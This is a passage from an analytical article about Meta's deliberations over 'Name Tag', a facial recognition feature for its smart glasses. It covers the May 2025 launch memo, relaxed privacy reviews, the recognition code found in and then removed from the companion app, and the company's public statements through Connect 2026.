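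Lawmakers could close the gap by making a company responsible for the faceprints its software creates, wherever the software stores them. This rule would also cover Samsung's photo app and the tools that already identify friends for blind users, unless lawmakers exempted them. Lawmakers would then have to decide how many people's faceprints a phone may store, and whether it may store those of anyone who has not agreed.

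## How Meta has handled the decision to release it

Meta does not need a regulator's approval to release Name Tag, so the decision is mostly its own. The company decided against facial recognition for its glasses in 2021 but had returned to the idea by early 2025. As of early December 2026, it has not announced a final decision.

### The decision in 2021

Zuckerberg and other executives considered face recognition while they were designing Meta's first smart glasses, The Information reported. The feature would have let a wearer identify someone they bumped into at a party. The executives dropped the idea because it raised too many technical problems and ethical questions about privacy.

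The technical problems have since become much smaller, and by June 2026 Meta had a recognition system that ran on an ordinary phone. The ethical questions have changed less, since a guest at a party has no more say over a stranger's glasses than they did in 2021. The legal risk has become clearer since Meta's 2024 settlement with Texas.

If ethical questions alone had been enough to stop the project in 2021, they should have stopped it again in 2025. Either technical problems mattered more in 2021 than the executives' reasons suggest, or the executives now see the ethics differently. A narrower design could resolve some of the ethical questions, but in February 2026 Meta was still considering letting the glasses recognize people with public accounts.

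### Why Meta returned to the idea

In early 2025, Meta discussed giving its glasses and other devices, such as earphones with cameras, software that identifies people by name. Three people involved described the discussions to The Information. The Times report of February 2026 relied on accounts from four people and on the internal memo. Kalley Huang co-wrote both articles, and some of the same people may have spoken to her twice, so the second report is only partly independent confirmation of the first. The memo adds more than the four accounts because it doesn't depend on anyone's memory.

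The reported reasons for the revival are not equally well supported. Three of the Times's sources said Zuckerberg wanted to set the glasses apart from competitors' devices and make the assistant more useful. The Times itself wrote that Meta renewed its efforts as the glasses became an unexpected commercial success and the Trump administration grew close to large technology companies, which describes the timing but doesn't quite establish a motive.

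The Information also linked the revival to less aggressive regulators in Washington, and it cited Google as another company rethinking privacy. In January 2025, Google offered buyouts to employees working on Privacy Sandbox, a project to remove the cookies advertisers use to track people around the web. If several companies were becoming bolder at once, the political climate is a more plausible explanation than a change in attitude at Meta alone.

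Strong sales have raised both the potential benefit and the risk of releasing the feature. In 2021, Meta would have been adding face recognition to a product nobody owned yet. Now a software update could make millions of existing glasses more useful, but a scandal could damage one of Meta's most successful devices.

Competition could also work against a release. The Times mentioned OpenAI, which has teased its own wearable AI devices, as a future rival. Name Tag would distinguish Meta's glasses from Google's, which hide faces from the assistant, but some customers may prefer Google's approach.

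### The May 2025 memo

In the best-known passage of the memo, Reality Labs predicted that it would "launch during a dynamic political environment", when "many civil society groups that we would expect to attack us" would be busy with other concerns, according to the Oman Observer's reprint of the Times article.

The memo is strong evidence that its writers were planning a launch, not just studying the idea. They also expected serious opposition and thought Meta would benefit if opponents had less time to fight the launch. Meta did not dispute the memo in the statement that the Times quoted.

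Launching the feature while civil society groups are distracted would leave bystanders with little representation, even if, as a defender of Meta could argue, every company considers how critics will react and tries to time difficult announcements well. Bystanders have no contract with Meta and can't influence the feature by refusing to buy the glasses, and civil society groups are among the few organizations that speak for them.

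The memo is weaker evidence about the company as a whole. Nobody has publicly identified who wrote it or shown that Zuckerberg or Bosworth approved it. The writers may also have chosen the date for other reasons and then listed the political climate as an advantage. Harrison Dupré goes slightly further than the quoted sentence in *Meta Furious Over Bombshell Smart Glasses Revelation*, writing that Meta considered such a period ideal for the launch.

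The plan may also have been out of date by the time the Times reported it, since Meta had not carried out the first stage, the release at a conference for blind people. Meta has not explained why. The simplest explanation is that the software wasn't ready, because the earliest Name Tag code WIRED found in the companion app dates from January 2026, but Meta could have given a few hundred attendees a special test version. There was also no sign of a release at the National Federation of the Blind's conference in July 2026.

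Meta's interest in blind users is probably sincere. It predates the memo, since Facebook tested its Accessibility Bot years earlier. Three people familiar with the work told the Times that Zuckerberg had supported efforts by Meta's AI research lab to use face recognition to help people with little or no sight. But Meta may also have known that blind people's support would make the feature harder to criticize, and the plan to start with them fits both motives.

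The prediction about the critics was wrong. EPIC wrote to the FTC on the day the Times published its report, and 75 organizations asked Meta to drop the feature two months later. The coalition included immigrant advocacy groups, according to Slashdot's *Meta Is Warned That Facial Recognition Glasses Will Arm Sexual Predators*. These groups had many other concerns in 2026, but immigration raids gave them a reason to worry about glasses that could identify people. The memo probably helped unite the opposition once it became public.

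### The change to privacy reviews

In January 2025, around the time it began discussing Name Tag, Meta relaxed the privacy reviews required by its FTC settlement. According to an internal post viewed by the Times, privacy teams now have less influence over releases, and Meta has limited how long a review can take.

Both changes could matter for Name Tag. Some questions about its risks take time to answer, such as what happens to the faceprint of a passer-by who isn't in the gallery, or how a woman could have her face removed from her former husband's gallery. A reviewer with a short deadline might miss these risks, and if a reviewer with little influence found them, Meta might release the product anyway.

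Employees who worked on risk reviews asked whether Meta would still comply with the settlement. Andie Millan, a director of risk review in Reality Labs, told them she believed the changes would "push the bounds" of the agreement. "Mark wants to push on it a little bit," she said, referring to Zuckerberg. The Times obtained a recording of the meeting.

Pushing the bounds of an agreement could mean going up to its limits or beyond them, and Millan was giving her opinion, not reporting a violation. Her remark is also only secondhand evidence of what Zuckerberg wanted.

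Nothing public shows that Meta changed the process for Name Tag. The Times described a change to reviews of Meta's products in general. But Millan worked in the division developing Name Tag, and she evidently thought the new process would test the limits of the settlement. This weakens Meta's assurance that it will take a "thoughtful approach" before any release, because much of that thought should happen in the privacy review.

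Nobody has reported whether Name Tag has gone through a review. Meta could argue that it doesn't need one until it is ready to release the feature. A regulator might ask whether sending the recognition code to customers' phones already modified a product.

### What Meta said while the code was in the app

In February 2026, Meta told the Times that it was "still thinking through options". Some Name Tag code was already in the companion app by then, but accounts differ on how much. Horne reported that Meta had added core components as early as January, and a June article in WIRED also said that much of the system was there by then. In July, WIRED gave a more careful timeline, with the first code in January and the core components in place by May.

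If the July timeline is right, Meta's February statement was less misleading than it seemed in June. The company may have been shipping early pieces of the feature while still deciding whom the glasses should recognize. Still, a reader of the statement was unlikely to guess that any of the code was on customers' phones.

| Date (2026) | What Meta said or did | What the companion app contained |
| --- | --- | --- |
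| 13 February | Said it was "still thinking through options" | Some Name Tag code |
| 4 June | Said it was only exploring such features | A recognition system that worked in a test but was off for ordinary users |
| 5 June | Released an update without the system | A few leftover fragments |
| 8 June | Repeated that it had made no final decision | The same fragments |

Meta promised in its June statement that if it decided to release something, it would do so "with full transparency", according to Harrison Dupré. The company declined to answer ten questions that WIRED sent before publishing its findings, including whether Meta had already created the database of faces. Meta also wouldn't say whether it was building the tool for people with little or no sight.

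Andy Stone, Meta's vice president of communications, defended the company's silence. Stone wrote on X that Meta could not have explained how the feature would work because "The feature doesn't exist!"

This is a reasonable answer to some of the questions. Meta may not have decided, for example, whether people would have to opt in. But it could have said whether it had already built a database and how long the code was designed to keep strangers' faces.

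Stone also complained that WIRED did not say the feature was not enabled until the fourth paragraph, or that Meta was only exploring it until the sixteenth. WIRED replied that it had called the system "unreleased" in the first full sentence. Stone had a fair point about emphasis, since Meta's lack of a final decision belongs near the top of any account. That doesn't make the findings false, and Meta did not tell WIRED which of them it considered misleading or dishonest.

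WIRED has an interest in defending its reporting, and Buchodi examined the code at WIRED's request. But Buchodi published the app's version number and enough detail for other researchers to repeat the analysis, and EFF confirmed that the app contained the code. The dispute is therefore mainly about what to call the software, not whether it was in the app.

### The removal on 5 June

Meta released a new version of the app on Friday 5 June, one day after the reports. WIRED compared it with the version from the day before and found that Meta had removed the face recognition software, the "Person recognized" alert and the folder for the faces of unidentified people. The new version still included a label in an internal debug menu and a link meant to open a recognized person's profile.

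Meta has not said why it removed the code. The Next Web wrote in a headline that the company denied any connection with the timing, but WIRED reported that Meta did not immediately answer whether it had planned the removal beforehand. Ars Technica's *One day after discovery, Meta pulls facial recognition code* (2026) reports that Stone told WIRED on 8 June, "No final decision has been made on what to do here, if anything".

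The reports very likely prompted the removal. Meta had kept Name Tag code in the app for about five months, then removed nearly all of it within a day of the reports. It also left in a link to parts of the system that were no longer there, which suggests that it was rushing. But large apps often contain forgotten fragments, and an already scheduled update could have come out the same day by coincidence.

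Quintin and Alajaji called the removal a victory. It was one in that phones with the new version no longer had a recognition system that Meta could turn on. The public also learned something about how the company reacts to exposure, but almost nothing about its plans, because deleting code from an app doesn't delete the engineers' own copy.

### Whether unreleased code matters

Meta's best defense is that Name Tag was unreleased code. No customer could use it, and no bystander is known to have lost privacy because of it. If Meta had built Name Tag, seen how often it named the wrong person and abandoned it, the public would have been right to welcome that decision, and writing the code would have been part of a responsible process.

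Treating every prototype as a broken promise is also risky, because a company that expects a scandal whenever someone finds unfinished code may hide its experiments better. Meta could test the next version in a separate app for employees, or run the recognition software on its servers, where researchers can't examine it.

This defense is more convincing for building the software than for sending it to the public. Engadget's *Meta quietly removes face-recognition code from its smart glasses app* notes that Meta paid employees to write and review the code and then ship it in a live product. The most obvious advantage of having the code on customers' phones was a quicker launch later.

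Critics also argue that Meta could restore the code as easily as it removed it. Quintin and Alajaji note that Meta refused to say whether it planned to bring the system back. They add that the company previously stopped using face recognition only after facing legal and financial consequences. Most phones install app updates automatically, so Meta could put the software back on millions of them within days.

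The critics are right about this, but if Meta put the code back in the app, the public would also get some warning. Researchers found the code in June because Meta had put it where anyone could look, and they now know which files to search for. It is harder to predict how much warning they would have, because Meta left the software switched off for months in 2026 but could release the code and turn it on in the same week next time.

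Quintin and Alajaji conclude that people need privacy laws that let them sue, because they can't rely on Meta's goodwill. The events of June support at least the claim about goodwill. Meta added the code to the app and later removed it without announcing either step, and its promise of "full transparency" applies only if it decides to release something.

### Bosworth's interview in July

About a month after Stone wrote that the feature didn't exist, Bosworth explained how it would work. He did so on the 8 July episode of Nicholas Thompson's podcast, The Most Interesting Thing in AI, in a part labeled "What's true and false about NameTag". The glasses would recognize people who had introduced themselves, as well as anyone the wearer had told the glasses to remember by saying something like "okay, this is David". "That's what we call a NameTags feature", Bosworth said, according to WIRED.

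Social Media Today, which reported on the same interview, called Meta's earlier response a "blatantly untrue denial". The criticism is understandable but too broad, because Meta said openly in June that it was exploring face recognition, and Stone denied only that a feature existed. Social Media Today also suggested that Meta attacked the press so that it could launch quietly later, but there is no direct evidence of this.

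When WIRED asked about the apparent contradiction, Meta spokesperson Ryan Daniels answered, "There is no contradiction." Bosworth had said that Name Tag *would* be a great feature, and Daniels bolded and underlined "would." Daniels is right that Bosworth's remark is not an announcement. But the interview makes it harder to accept Stone's explanation for leaving the questions unanswered, because Bosworth could describe who would be in the gallery and where the app would store the faces without waiting for the product to exist.

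Bosworth also wanted the feature for reasons beyond accessibility. "You'd use it", he told Thompson. "I'd use it." He described recognizing people at parties but not remembering when they had last talked. Meta calls this "the cocktail party problem". The Information gave almost the same example for the idea Meta dropped in 2021.

So blind users are not the only intended users, and they may not have been the original ones. Meta's accessibility argument may be sincere, but the company has used it selectively. Daniels put blind users first in his reply to WIRED, writing that the feature would "particularly" answer their requests, but in June the company would not say whether it was building the tool for them.

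A gallery of people the wearer has met would also carry less legal risk than one Meta filled itself. Bosworth mentioned the biometric laws of Illinois and Texas in the interview, so the company has them in mind. The appeals court's decision for Samsung in August probably made this version look safer, but a case about Apple's Photos app could still make it look riskier. In 2021, a federal judge allowed that case to proceed because a company might "possess" faceprints on users' devices without exclusive control of them, and it became a class action in June 2026, according to WIRED.

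Gizmodo reported that Bosworth has also compared the controversy over smart glasses to the earlier one over camera phones. If Meta's executives expect the objections to fade in the same way, they have a reason to wait rather than give up. But people got used to strangers who might photograph them, and a stranger normally can't identify someone from a photograph, so the comparison is a poor guide to Name Tag.

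### Connect and the months since

Meta's annual Connect conference on 23 September would have been an obvious occasion to introduce Name Tag. Huamani and Ortutay's report for the Associated Press lists many new products and features but does not mention face recognition. According to *Meta outlines Muse, AI glasses and VR device updates at Connect 2026* (Hutchinson, 2026), the main focus was Muse, Meta's AI agent. News reports would almost certainly have covered the launch of such a controversial feature, though they might have left out a passing remark on stage.

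Meta did announce an accessibility feature for its glasses. Hearing enhancement will turn supported models into an over-the-counter hearing aid for people with mild to moderate hearing loss, and will cost $150 or come with a subscription. Meta was therefore willing to promote the glasses as an aid for disabled people, but the AP reported nothing from the company about the request that Bosworth had said blind people make most often.

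Meta also introduced its first glasses without a camera, according to *Meta Connect 2026* (2026). They give customers who dislike cameras an alternative, but they don't show that Meta is retreating from face recognition, since it released new camera glasses at the same event.

Meta may have stayed silent because the feature wasn't finished, or because the company wanted to avoid repeating the arguments of June in front of an audience it had invited to see Muse. It may also have been waiting for the courts or reconsidering the project. There is little evidence for any of these explanations, and Name Tag's absence from one conference doesn't mean that Meta has dropped it.

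Since then, Meta has neither announced the feature nor publicly abandoned it. The patent application that Cox described in August is weak evidence of Meta's current plans. The Times wrote that Name Tag could arrive "as soon as" 2026, so its report would not be wrong if 2026 ended without a release.

Meta could also release Name Tag without another conference. It could offer the feature first to wearers in its early access program, as it did with autocapture, or to a small group of blind users, as the 2025 memo proposed. Most bystanders would have no way of knowing who was in the test.
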